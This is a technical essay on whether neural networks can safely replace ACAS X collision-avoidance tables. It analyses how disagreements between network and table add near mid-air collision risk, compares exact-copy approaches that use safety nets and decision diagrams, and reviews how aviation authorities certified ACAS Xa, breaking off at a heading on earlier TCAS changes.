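*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved the lemma for decisions that go on indefinitely. An encounter has a limited number of decisions, and *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives the version for that case.

We can imagine flying the same set of encounters in many rounds. In the first round, the table makes every decision. In the next, the network decides for the first second and then hands over to the table. Each further round delays the handover by one second, until the network makes every decision.

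Two neighbouring rounds differ in only one decision. Suppose the network hands over after five seconds in one round and after six in the next. For the first five seconds the flights are the same. In the sixth, the aircraft follows the table's advisory in one round and the network's in the other, and from then on it follows the table in both. If the two advisories agree, so does the probability of an NMAC. If not, the change in that probability is the cost of the disagreement. Adding up the changes from round to round gives the whole difference between network and table:

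$$P_{\text{network}} - P_{\text{table}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_t(s_t, a_{\text{network}}) - p_t(s_t, a_{\text{table}})\,\big]$$

Here p_t(s, a) is the probability of an NMAC if the aircraft follows advisory a in state s at second t and follows the table afterwards, s_t is the state the aircraft reaches at second t with the network in control, and E is the average over encounters.

In this invented encounter, the network disagrees with the table twice:

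| The network is in control | Probability of an NMAC |
|---|---|
| never | 2.0% |
| until just after the first disagreement | 2.3% |
| until just after the second disagreement | 2.2% |
| throughout | 2.2% |

The first disagreement adds 0.3 percentage points and the second takes away 0.1, so the network's risk is 0.2 points higher than the table's.

The states have to come from flights with the network in control, because the network may lead the aircraft into situations that the table avoids. Adding up the same costs at the places where the network would have disagreed during the table's flights could miss those situations, a problem Kakade and Langford call a "measure mismatch". Researchers could use the table's flights only if they calculated each cost with the network in control afterwards.

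### Rare and costly, or common and cheap

The harm therefore depends on how often an aircraft meets a disagreement and how much each one costs. Suppose the table's NMAC probability is 1.5 in 10,000 encounters, close to the figures from the simulations by Julian and colleagues, and compare two invented networks:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with a disagreement | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
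| NMAC probability added by each disagreement | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| Extra NMACs in 10 million encounters | 1 | 500 |
| Increase over the table's 1,500 | 0.07% | 33% |

If each encounter involves 40 decisions, network A agrees with the table in 99.75 per cent of its decisions and network B in 99.99975 per cent. Network B is much more dangerous even though it matches the table much more closely.

The cost of a disagreement depends heavily on timing. Suppose two aircraft fly head-on at the same altitude, one of them at 700 feet per second, and the intruder flies straight. The table orders a strong turn. The network gives clear of conflict for one second, after which the aircraft follows the table. This is how far the aircraft moves sideways before the two would have met:

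| Time left when the table orders the turn | Sideways distance, turning at once | Sideways distance, turning a second late | NMAC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 6,685 feet | 6,088 feet | no |
| 6 s | 654 feet | 456 feet | only if it turns late |
| 3 s | 165 feet | 73 feet | either way |

An agreement rate gives every disagreement the same weight, but the harm a disagreement does can depend on when it occurs. When the intruder is 20 seconds away, the disagreement is harmless because the table can still correct it. At 6 seconds, the same disagreement causes a near mid-air collision (NMAC). At 3 seconds, it makes no difference because it is too late for either advisory to help.

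To rank real disagreements by cost, researchers would need p for every state and advisory. The table's own scores are not enough, because they combine the risk of an NMAC with the penalties for alerting. A difference of one point could mean more risk or just an extra alert. Katz and colleagues give a formula that leaves out the penalties:

$$p(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\; p\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

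T is the probability that state s′ comes next, and π(s′) is the advisory that the system gives there. If a state is already an NMAC, its NMAC probability is 1. Katz and colleagues applied the method to networks, but using the table as π would show how much each disagreement at a grid point changes the probability of an NMAC. Anyone could do this for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, because their tables are open source.

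### Close scores and reversals

Most disagreements probably do little harm, because small score errors can overturn only a small lead. Training a network on squared score errors also strongly discourages harmful changes, since it takes errors totalling at least 10 points to overturn a 10-point lead. Training a network to learn only the best advisory, as Christensen and colleagues did, does not discourage them unless an extra penalty is added, because a wrong choice counts the same whether the scores were nearly tied or far apart.

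A near-tie can still be dangerous if the network keeps switching between the options. When an intruder is straight ahead, left and right may score equally, and either works if the aircraft keeps to it. An aircraft that turns left for three seconds and right for the next three is back on its original heading with six fewer seconds to escape. In the lemma, the initial choice between left and right does no harm, but each switch does more harm than the one before because less time remains.

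This may help explain why the first array of small networks that Julian and colleagues tested had more NMACs than the table. That array often reversed its advisories, but Julian and colleagues did not report whether the extra NMACs happened in the encounters with reversals.

### How can a network do better than its table?

If the table is exactly optimal for the model behind it, a network that departs from the table cannot get a higher total score in that model. The table always picks the advisory with the highest score, so every difference in the lemma either is zero or lowers the network's total score.

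The total score includes the penalties for alerts and reversals. A network could therefore have fewer NMACs than an optimal table, even within the model, if it alerted more. The 447 MB folded table, which had fewer NMACs and more alerts than the original, may be an example. But the large network of Julian and colleagues had fewer NMACs, fewer alerts and fewer reversals. Unless it did worse on something they did not count, such as the strength of the turns, its advantage must have another source, if it was more than chance:

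- **Interpolation.** The table is at best optimal at its grid points, and the network may choose better between them.
- **Thinning.** The network learned from the thinned-out table, not from the full one that dynamic programming produced.
- **The simulation.** The simulated aircraft and sensors may have behaved differently from those in the model.

Researchers could narrow down why the network scored better by simulating both network and table in the model, using the model's own probabilities for how the aircraft move and no sensor errors. If the network still had the better total score, interpolation or thinning would have to be the reason. If the advantage disappeared, it would depend on details of the original simulation and might not carry over to real traffic.

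The same differences can make a disagreement worse than the scores indicate. Two advisories with nearly equal scores in the model may differ more in how safe they are in real flight, for instance if real intruders hold their vertical speed for longer than they do in the model.

### Can errors build up over a flight?

Each decision affects the situations that follow, so one error can lead to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this for programs that learn by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

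$$J_{\text{copy}} \le J_{\text{expert}} + T^2\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost of T decisions, each costing between 0 and 1, and ε is the share of decisions in which the copy departs from the expert, in situations the expert would meet. More decisions give more chances of a first error, and they also leave more time for that error to lead to others. The result is the square of T.

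Ross and colleagues quote an example from Kääriäinen in which each prediction takes the previous one as an input, much as the collision-avoidance networks take the previous advisory. Suppose a program makes 40 yes-or-no predictions and gets 1 per cent of them wrong when its input is correct. If errors didn't carry over, it would make 0.4 errors on average. Because they do, the average is about 6.4 by the formula Ross and colleagues give.

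The bound is lower for NMACs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the square appears only because the total penalty can grow with the number of decisions. An encounter counts as at most one NMAC, so its total penalty is at most 1 and the extra risk is at most Tε. This holds because the network and table fly the same path until they first disagree, so the network can't add more NMACs than there are encounters with a disagreement.

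Even this bound is too loose to be very useful. With 40 decisions and disagreement in 0.1 per cent of them, it allows an extra NMAC probability of 4 per cent, more than 250 times the table's 1.5 in 10,000. Guaranteeing at most 10 per cent more NMACs than the table would require the network to disagree no more than once in about 2.7 million decisions. This limit is so strict because the bound treats every disagreement as causing an NMAC.

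Limiting the risk that each disagreement can add helps much more. Ross and colleagues prove that the total added risk is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single departure can add if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is now measured over the situations that the copy meets. A network that disagreed in 2 per cent of its decisions would have at most 10 per cent more NMACs if no disagreement added more than about 0.00002 to the probability of an NMAC. But u is a maximum, and in the head-on example above a one-second delay raises that probability from 0 to 1.

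The collision-avoidance networks also have an advantage over most programs that copy an expert. A program trained on demonstrations learns only from situations the expert gets into, so it may not have learned how to recover from an error. Julian and colleagues trained their networks on every grid point in the table, including situations that an aircraft following the table would never reach. However, the training gave every point equal weight, even though some situations matter more than others.

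Ross and colleagues' own remedy, DAgger, would suit these networks well. It runs the trained network, records the situations that arise, labels each with the expert's action, and adds these examples to the training data. Labeling is often laborious because the expert is a person, but here the expert is a table, and each label takes one lookup.

When the output is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, errors can grow even faster. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that for some systems they grow exponentially with the number of steps. An aircraft following a network might also drift this way from the path it would take under the table, but its extra NMAC risk would still be at most Tε.

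### New near collisions in place of old ones

The lemma gives an average, so an NMAC that the network prevents cancels one that it adds. In the larger study by Julian and colleagues, the table had 1,472 NMACs and the final array of networks had 1,451. If both flew the same encounters and every encounter counted equally, the array could have prevented as few as 21 of the table's NMACs and added none, or prevented all 1,472 and added 1,451 new ones.

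In machine learning, a "negative flip" is a case that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the term for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They compared two copies of the same network that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both classified 78.3 per cent of the test images correctly, but they gave different answers for 10.4 per cent. If half of those differences were for the worse, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors in about 5 per cent of all images without changing the accuracy. Two networks trained on the same collision-avoidance table could likewise agree with it equally often but disagree with it in different places, so a simulation or proof for one would not cover the other.

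Negative flips also occur when the new system is much better. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced an older keyword search method with newer ones based on neural networks. In one test of 3,452 questions, the number with a relevant passage among the first ten results rose from 1,600 to 2,959. The new method fixed 1,422 questions and broke 63. The same pattern appears when language models judge whether a document answers a query. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 loses 6.7 per cent of the older model's correct judgements under one set of instructions.

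It is hard to predict which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict this from signals such as the new model's confidence, and no signal worked best for every task and update. They also sent the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model. This clearly raised overall accuracy in only one of the three examples they describe, because the old model also got some of those questions wrong. Part of the task is easier with a collision-avoidance table, because developers can find every disagreement at the grid points by running the network on all of them. They still have to work out which disagreements lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

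According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips in image classifiers typically lie close to the border between two answers. A network and the table it replaces are also most likely to disagree near such borders. But while a wrong image label is wrong however close the decision was, two advisories with nearly equal scores may both avoid the collision.

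Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right. Negative flips made up 6.4 per cent of all cases when they retrained a network without this method and 2.4 per cent with it, while the error rate was almost the same. To do this with a collision-avoidance table, developers would have to know where the table is right. They could partly determine this for vertical advisories from the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues worked out.

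Protecting old successes can reduce the overall gain. When Irankhah and Arif merged the results of the old and new search methods, still showing only ten, the number of questions that the old method got right and its replacement got wrong fell from 63 to 12. But the net gain over the old method also fell, from 1,359 questions to 997.

Whether it matters that new NMACs replace old ones is partly a value judgement. Suppose the table and the network each have seven NMACs in the same set of encounters, but the table induces two of them and the network induces five. They look equally safe by total count, but the network's five would not have happened without it. For example, a public ACAS Xu network induces an NMAC by turning its aircraft into the path of an intruder approaching from behind. Pilots have more reason to distrust a system that causes most of the near collisions its aircraft has.

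### Risk in one kind of encounter

An average can also hide an increase that falls on only some aircraft. Take these invented figures for a million encounters:

| Kind of encounter | Number | NMACs with the table | NMACs with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder overtakes from behind | 100,000 | 10 | 20 |
| All others | 900,000 | 140 | 126 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 150 | 146 |

The network has 3 per cent fewer NMACs than the table overall, but twice as many when an intruder overtakes. For an operator of slow drones, half of all encounters might be with overtaking intruders. That operator would have 33 per cent more NMACs with the network than with the table.

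It is plausible that harm would fall unevenly across encounters. In Bak and Tran's random simulations, the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) at the same altitude mostly involved a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder, though it is unknown whether the table does better there. Irankhah and Arif also found uneven losses when they tested new search methods on two collections of questions. The new methods failed on about 2 per cent of the questions where the old one had succeeded in one collection and 9 to 12 per cent in the other, even though total successes rose in both.

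Researchers would find such differences if they applied the formula from Katz and colleagues in the same way to both systems, or if they ran simulations and reported the results separately for each kind of encounter.

### When the other aircraft also manoeuvres

Two advisories that would each avoid a collision can together cause one. Suppose two aircraft fly head-on, one north and one south, each at 700 feet per second. If both make a strong right turn six seconds before they would meet, the northbound aircraft moves about 650 feet east and the southbound one about 650 feet west, so they pass about 1,300 feet apart. If the northbound aircraft turns right and the southbound one turns left, both move about 650 feet east and are still on course to collide.

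In a perfectly symmetrical encounter, the situation looks the same from each aircraft, so two aircraft that use the same table, or the same network, get the same advisory and turn apart. But if the table rates a right turn slightly higher and the network rates a left turn slightly higher, an aircraft using the table and one using the network will turn into each other's path. The same disagreement would do almost no harm against an intruder that flies straight.

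The table's scores don't reflect that harm if they come from a model in which the intruder moves independently, as in HorizontalCAS. The lemma still applies, but only if the state includes which system the intruder has and the calculation of p accounts for how that system will respond.

Real systems coordinate the two aircraft's advisories instead of relying on symmetry. Two TCAS II units exchange radio messages so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. ACAS X coordinates through its online costs, which lower the scores of advisories that conflict with the other aircraft's choice. A network that produces scores can use the same mechanism if the costs are large enough to change its advisory. They were often too small to do so with the first networks of Julian and colleagues. A copy that stores only the best advisory has no second choice if a message rules that advisory out.

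During a gradual replacement, many encounters would be between an aircraft with the table and one with the network. Neither of the simulation studies by Julian and colleagues tested this mixture, because the intruder always kept to its own path. Julian and colleagues also show one simulation of ten aircraft that all use the network. Starting from random positions, the aircraft flew for 80 seconds and never came closer to each other than 5,564 feet, although a few reversed their turns. This is encouraging for a fleet with identical networks.

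### What pilots and controllers expect

The lemma also requires an advisory to have the same effect whichever system gives it, which may not be true when people are involved. Pilots used to the table's advice may hesitate when the network alerts at an unusual moment or advises turning the opposite way, and a controller may have cleared airspace on the wrong side for that turn.

A small loss of pilots' trust could matter more than the measured differences between network and table. In Kuchar and Drumm's figures for TCAS in Europe, the risk ratio is 0.02 if both pilots comply and 0.23 if one doesn't respond. Suppose one pilot ignores the advice in 1 per cent of encounters because it is unfamiliar, and both pilots otherwise always comply. The average risk ratio then rises from 0.02 to 0.0221, or about 10 per cent more NMACs. By comparison, the final array of Julian and colleagues differed from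 the table by only about 1 per cent.

ACAS Xu's turning logic may be less exposed to this problem, since an uncrewed aircraft can carry out its advisories automatically. But controllers and the crews of other aircraft still have to anticipate what it will do, and the final array reversed its turns somewhat more often than the table did. Simulations in which the aircraft follows every advisory can't show how people would react to those reversals. Researchers would have to test both systems with pilots and controllers.

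## What does exact agreement cost, and what does it buy?

A replacement that always gives the table's advisory cannot cause a near mid-air collision (NMAC) that the table would have avoided, so nobody has to work out which disagreements do harm. Several research groups have built such replacements, which need little memory. Developers could probably do without the network and store the table's advisories directly. But the agreement covers only the best advisory, for one intruder whose position and speed the system knows exactly, and the full system also uses the table's scores.

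### The table as the specification

Damour and colleagues treat the table as the system's specification. They hold that a replacement has to give the same advisories because the table is part of a standard that aviation authorities have recognised. They consider the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested with Reluplex too weak for certification, partly because those properties have no explicit link to the standard.

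The ACAS X standard leaves room for a replacement of this kind. EUROCAE, the European body that publishes it, says the description of the algorithms gives manufacturers "maximum freedom" while ensuring the intended output. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the document does not discuss how the designers optimized the tables, so a manufacturer with only that document can't recalculate them and has to take their numbers as given.

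### Boxes and a stored extract

Damour and colleagues combine networks with a safety net, which is a stored extract of the table:

1. They train the networks on the table.
2. A verification program runs the box test described earlier, which allows the network only advisories that the table gives at a corner of the same box.
3. They store the table's entries for every box that fails.
4. In flight, a check module finds out whether the current state lies in a failed box. If it does, the system uses the stored entries, and otherwise it runs the network.

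Most boxes are quick to check. A program called DeepPoly calculates limits that the network's scores can't exceed anywhere in a box, and the box passes if those limits rule out every forbidden advisory. This step took about 15 minutes for each set of networks. Reluplex and a similar program called Planet then took 48 to 63 hours to check the remaining boxes, which lay mostly where the system orders turns.

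The 304,000 boxes cover only one pair of speeds, 438 feet per second for the aircraft and 414 for the intruder. Covering all the speeds in the table would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. If the computing time grew in proportion, the slow checks would take at least eight months, and they would still cover only aircraft at the same altitude.

Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are usually the worst case, because slower aircraft get similar advisories. The argument doesn't cover faster aircraft, and it is doubtful for unequal speeds, which are typical of the collisions Bak and Tran found with the public networks.

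The safety net itself is tiny. Locating a failed box takes 24 bytes, so the published memory figures also show roughly how many boxes failed:

| Networks | Memory to locate failed boxes | Failed boxes | Share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published earlier, apparently the public ACAS Xu networks | 974 kB | about 41,000 | 13% |
| New, six hidden layers of 50 units | 4.1 kB | about 170 | 0.06% |
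| New, hidden layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16 units | 4.0 kB | about 170 | 0.05% |

Christensen and colleagues give sizes of 162 kB and 39 kB for the two new sets. That would mean more failed boxes, but still very little memory. The table entries for each failed box take some additional memory.

Reported sizes for the networks also differ. Damour and colleagues give 150 MB for the earlier networks, while Pagetti (2023), a co-author, gives 3 MB in a later presentation. The lower figure is more plausible, because 45 networks with about 13,000 four-byte weights each take up about 2.4 MB.

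The first new set of networks has the same shape as the public networks but failed in far fewer boxes, by a factor of about 240 on the paper's own figures and a factor of six on those of Christensen and colleagues. This supports the suspicion that the public networks learned from a different table. It also suggests that small networks can match the newer tables much better than the comparison by Boniol and colleagues implied.

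Damour and colleagues write that their system's outputs will be exactly the same as the table's, but their test does not guarantee that. Suppose the table gives "clear of conflict" at 8,000 feet, "weak left" at 10,000 feet and "clear of conflict" at 12,000 feet. A network that gives "clear of conflict" at all three distances passes the test, because each box between adjacent grid points has a corner with that advisory. A network can therefore pass even if it loses an alert region one grid point wide.

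### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by running the network at every grid point and storing the table's advisory wherever the network's differs. In flight, the system rounds the measured values to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory if there is one, or the network's if there isn't. This method needs no verification program, and it matches the table at every grid point however bad the network is, though a worse network makes the list of exceptions longer.

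The researchers looked for the network design that needs the least memory overall. They trained networks with two to seven hidden layers of 25 to 200 units and compared three rules for computing each unit's output. The best networks had three to five layers of 50 to 100 units and used the standard rule, which replaces negative values with zero. Larger networks were generally no more accurate, and their results varied more between training runs.

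They also found that, among the smaller networks, those that learned only the best advisory typically left less than a tenth as many exceptions as those that learned all the scores. Damour and colleagues had found that learning the scores worked better, but Christensen and colleagues say Damour's team tried the alternative on only one network design.

In the final systems, the networks give the right advisory at more than 97 per cent of grid points, and the exceptions cover the rest:

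| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with three layers of 100 units | 9, with five layers of 100 units |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

Both would fit into the 512 MB of a recent flight management computer (one MiB is about 1.05 MB). The VerticalCAS exceptions take up so much space because the search structure uses about 280 bytes for each. Christensen and colleagues calculate that 17 bytes would be enough, which would reduce the whole system to about 20 MiB.

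They compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs and report a reduction of almost a thousandfold for HorizontalCAS. But HorizontalCAS is a much smaller system than ACAS X. The version they used has 2.15 million grid points, a tenth of the number Julian and Kochenderfer described. A plain list of the best advisories in grid order, with one byte for each, would take 2.1 MiB, less than half as much as the safety net and its networks. For VerticalCAS the list would take 35 MiB, or 17 MiB with two advisories packed into each byte. At this scale, therefore, the networks save no memory.

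Compression matters more for the ACAS Xu tables that Boniol and colleagues used, which have about 449 million states. A plain list of advisories would take 449 MB at one byte each, or 168 MB at three bits each. If networks matched the tables at 99.65 per cent of states, as they do for HorizontalCAS, the roughly 1.6 million exceptions would take 33 MB at 21 bytes each. At the VerticalCAS rate of 97.77 per cent, the exceptions would take 210 MB, and the three-bit list would again be smaller.

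Christensen and colleagues expect a production system to be much larger. They estimate 1.2 billion states for each horizontal network, or 48 billion for 40 networks. That is about a hundred times as many as in the tables of Boniol and colleagues, so the estimate may be too high for the horizontal logic.

### At the points or between them

The two safety nets guarantee different things. Christensen and colleagues guarantee the table's advisory at each grid point, but between grid points the advisory depends on rounding. In HorizontalCAS, the direction to the intruder has a grid value every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift an intruder 13,000 feet away by about 1,000 feet sideways. A table with the nearest-point rule makes the same error, but one with interpolated scores does not. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee between grid points to future work.

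Damour and colleagues cover that space, but where the corners of a box have different advisories, the network may switch between them anywhere inside. An aircraft could then begin a turn slightly earlier or later than it would with the table, and follow a different path from there. Earlier simulations of the table therefore don't apply exactly to this design. They apply to the rounded design as long as the simulated table used the nearest grid point and the system knew the exact state of a single intruder.

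### An exact copy without a network

Boniol and colleagues store the advisories in binary decision diagrams, which are networks of yes-or-no questions. For example, a small table might order a turn only if the intruder is near, approaching and at the same altitude. Listing every combination of answers takes eight entries, but a decision diagram needs only three questions, because a "no" to any of them leads straight to the advisory "clear of conflict". In larger diagrams, different paths can also share later questions, which saves more space.

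For ACAS Xu, each question is about one bit of the state. Boniol and colleagues use 30 bits, with six each for the distance and the two angles, and four each for the two speeds and the time to loss of vertical separation. They number the grid values so that neighbouring values differ in only one bit, which makes it easier to share questions. A better question order also reduced the diagram for the table used after a strong right turn from 902,180 questions to 483,638.

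The questions about the time to loss of vertical separation came last. Boniol and colleagues conclude that this variable influences the advisory relatively little, so it may have been a poor choice for dividing the table among the 45 networks.

The diagrams are far smaller than the tables:

| Form of storage | Memory for one previous advisory | Memory for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Table with all scores | 944 MB | 4,720 MB |
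| Plain list of advisories, three bits each | 34 MB | 168 MB |
| Decision diagrams | 1.8–2.8 MB | 11.9 MB |
| Networks without a safety net | 0.5 MB | 2.4 MB |

Much of the saving comes from leaving out the scores, but the diagrams are still at least 12 times smaller than a plain list. They fit easily within the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues gave as the practical limit for older aircraft computers. The networks alone are smaller but don't match the table exactly. Boniol and colleagues cite a thesis by Clavière in which networks with a safety net needed about 65 MB, even with one variable fixed. That is far more than the few kilobytes reported by Damour and colleagues, so the memory a safety net needs evidently depends heavily on the networks and on how much of the table it covers.

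The researchers converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and compared the code's output with every entry in the tables. They also timed the largest diagram and the networks on ten million random states. These are the times for one decision in microseconds:

| Computer | Network, average | Diagram, average | Network, longest | Diagram, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3,010 | 2,640 |
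| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 7.4 | 16,358 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 2.9 | 5,267 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 5.4 | 4,574 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 3.1 | 1,400 | 188 |

On the desktop computer, a lookup in the original table took 123 microseconds on average. The table was too big for the four small boards.

The network times are questionable because the shortest on the desktop, 0.009 microseconds, is too short for the roughly 13,000 multiplications that one of these networks requires. Some of the measured calls probably did not run a whole network. Speed gives little reason to prefer either method anyway, since ACAS X has one second for each round of decisions, and even the slowest network call in the table, repeated for 30 intruders, would take half a second.

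The diagram's running time was most predictable on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a single task. Every decision took between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds. But the diagram used more than 70 per cent of the chip's internal memory, and it apparently covered only one of the five previous advisories, so the full set of diagrams would need a larger chip or external memory.

Decision diagrams also make it easy to test rules about single decisions. Boniol and colleagues write a rule as a second diagram and have the computer look for states that break it. If it finds none, the rule holds for the whole table. Otherwise, it produces an example. One of their rules is that a slower intruder directly behind the aircraft, flying in nearly the same direction, should not trigger an alert at distances from 8,500 to 62,000 feet. This rule holds in all five tables. Many verification programs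 for networks can't easily handle a condition such as "slower than the aircraft", because they limit each speed separately.

### The missing scores

Neither the diagrams nor the networks of Christensen and colleagues supply the scores the full system needs when an intruder's position is uncertain or there are several intruders.

The networks of Damour and colleagues do produce scores, but the box test checks only which advisory is best. That isn't enough when there are two intruders. In this invented example, the network gives the table's best advisory for each intruder but the opposite turn for both together:

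| | Table: left | Table: right | Network: left | Network: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First intruder | −4 | −5 | −4 | −6.5 |
| Second intruder | −9 | −7 | −9 | −7 |
| Sum | −13 | −12 | −13 | −13.5 |

The aircraft turns right with the table but left with the network, because the network's score for a right turn is 1.5 points too low for the first intruder. The box test would not have found this error.

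A limit on the score errors would help. If no score differs from the table's by more than ε, the sum for n intruders is off by at most nε, and the advisory will stay the same whenever the table's best score leads the next by more than 2nε. For one intruder in an uncertain position, a lead of more than 2ε is enough, because the weights add up to 1. But the advisory could still change in near-ties, and a safety net can't easily store exceptions for every combination of intruders.

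Requiring exact agreement therefore weakens the case for a network. A system that needs only the best advisory can use decision diagrams, which are compact and exact. If it needs the scores too, a network is still by far the smallest copy available, but nobody has shown that its advisories match the table's once the system combines the scores. Boniol and colleagues suggest separately handling the large regions where the advisory is obviously clear of conflict, which might free enough space in the diagrams to store scores.

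### Does evidence about the table carry over?

If an exact copy of the table also uses the table's rule between grid points, all the simulations and proofs for the table with a single, precisely known intruder also apply to the copy. Developers can show this by comparing two lists of advisories, without an encounter model or a statistical test. An aircraft with the copy and an aircraft with the table also behave like two aircraft with the table, so there is no danger that they turn into each other's path because their logic differs.

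Damour and colleagues set out their argument as a 120-element assurance case, which links each claim about the system to the reasoning and evidence behind it. Its core premise is that the table's advisories define correct behaviour. The networks must therefore match those advisories, the safety net must cover every place where the networks don't, and the check module must switch correctly between the networks and the safety net. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, developed this argument further using a draft industry standard. They warned that parts of the argument might have to change when the final standard appeared.

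The assurance case also lists reasons why its conclusions might be wrong. One is that using standardized data may not be enough to demonstrate conformity. Authorities have recognised the table, but Damour and colleagues think even a correct copy of it may need further validation, because engineers can't trace a network's output back to individual requirements as they can with ordinary code. They therefore developed simulations that compare the networks with the table in many kinds of encounter, and planned further simulations and closed-loop analyses.

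The work of Christensen and colleagues suggests a reply to this concern. Engineers need to understand how a network works to predict what it will do with untested inputs, and their design has none, because the system rounds every input to a tested grid point. They argue that the full sweep already covers several of the checks that the European aviation regulator, EASA, expects.

This is convincing for one intruder in a known state, where a simulation could only repeat the table's results or reveal a programming mistake. Developers would still have to repeat the sweep on the aircraft's computer, because a tiny difference in arithmetic could reverse a near-tie. For several intruders or imperfect sensors, Damour and colleagues are right to want simulations, because the combined scores can produce advisories that the sweep never checked.

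### Faults and improvements

An exact copy also keeps the table's faults, and a safety net can restore a fault that the network happened to avoid. In the head-on encounter from run 13, the safety net would have replaced a network's safer "climb 1,500" with "do not climb".

Defenders of exact agreement can reply that faults should be corrected in the table, because every copy then gets the correction. The designers of ACAS X intended the table to change. In a presentation on the system, Moss (2015) lists a faster update process and easier adaptation to changing airspace among its advantages. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes the evaluation of one proposed change to ACAS Xa, using simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Developers could make a new copy in days or weeks after such a change, judging by the training times in Christensen and colleagues'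 work.

But some improvements don't fit into a table. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, a concept paper, proposes training a network on the original problem instead of compressing the standard table, with more observations, more possible actions and several intruders at once. A second intruder alone would add a distance, two angles and a speed, which would make the table about 750,000 times as large on the grid that Boniol and colleagues describe. Nobody could calculate such a table in full, so a network for this problem would need a different specification.

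A specification could require a result instead of particular advisories. Pagetti's presentation gives the intended function of ACAS Xu as keeping the intruder out of a protected zone around the aircraft, and the table is only one way to do that. Teuber and colleagues applied this kind of test to the VerticalCAS networks. A network passes if its actions stay within a control envelope, the set of actions proved safe in each state. It may differ from the table wherever several advisories are safe, but it may not copy an advisory outside the envelope when a safe one exists.

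A control envelope is a less complete specification than the table because it doesn't limit unnecessary alerts. A network that issued a safe climb advisory in every encounter would satisfy the envelope, but it would disrupt traffic and pilots would soon stop trusting it. The table's scores include a penalty for alerting, so a network that matches the table also keeps the table's balance between safety and disruption.

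## How do aviation authorities judge a replacement?

Aviation authorities accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II without requiring its developers to show that it orders a climb or descent whenever TCAS II would. The developers compared how many near mid-air collisions (NMACs), alerts and reversals the two systems had in simulation. A neural network that replaces an ACAS X table is different because the table is part of a published standard. The network's developers could either show that it conforms to the standard or ask permission to depart from it.

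### ACAS Xa and TCAS II

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the worldwide rules for collision-avoidance systems in Annex 10, Volume IV of its founding convention. ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020) estimated that ACAS Xa would have about 20 per cent fewer NMACs than TCAS II version 7.1, along with fewer reversals and unnecessary alerts. The estimate came from the safety simulation that engineers had already used to study TCAS II. ICAO's Council approved the amendment on 7 March 2022 (*Adoption of Amendment 91 to Annex 10, Volume IV*, 2022).

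The gain is small compared with what TCAS already achieves. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews respond. In the second case, about 1.6 per cent of the original risk remains. A further 20 per cent reduction would bring that to 1.3 per cent.

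Safety was therefore only part of the case for ACAS X. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Manual (Doc 9863)* sets out a more modest expectation than the 2020 proposal, which is that ACAS X will minimize nuisance alerts "while maintaining existing levels of safety". The system also had to suit air traffic control and be acceptable to pilots. Holland and Olson (2013) report that the developers first optimized it for safety and fewer alerts, then retuned it repeatedly to improve on these other measures, so early versions evidently fell short on them.

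Pilots were not supposed to notice much difference between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. Both systems use the same set of vertical advisories, though ACAS Xa may issue a different one or issue it at a different time. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the cockpit displays and general training are also the same.

ICAO wrote new rules where ACAS X did not fit the existing ones. For instance, TCAS II must normally give its first traffic warning no more than 20 seconds before an advisory, while ACAS X only has to give the warning early enough for the crew to prepare. TCAS II ends an advisory after certain tests are met in two consecutive cycles, while ACAS X keeps it until the intruder is no longer a threat.

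It is less clear whether ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS II on any measure. ICAO's draft stated that ACAS X was better "in all categories" of performance listed in the annex. *ANO10 Volume IV* (2024), the version that the Civil Aviation Authority of Bangladesh (CAAB) adopted as national rules, omits that phrase and states only that performance has improved. Either organization could have removed it, for any number of reasons. Even better averages in every category would not rule out new NMACs in some encounters.

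### Earlier changes to TCAS

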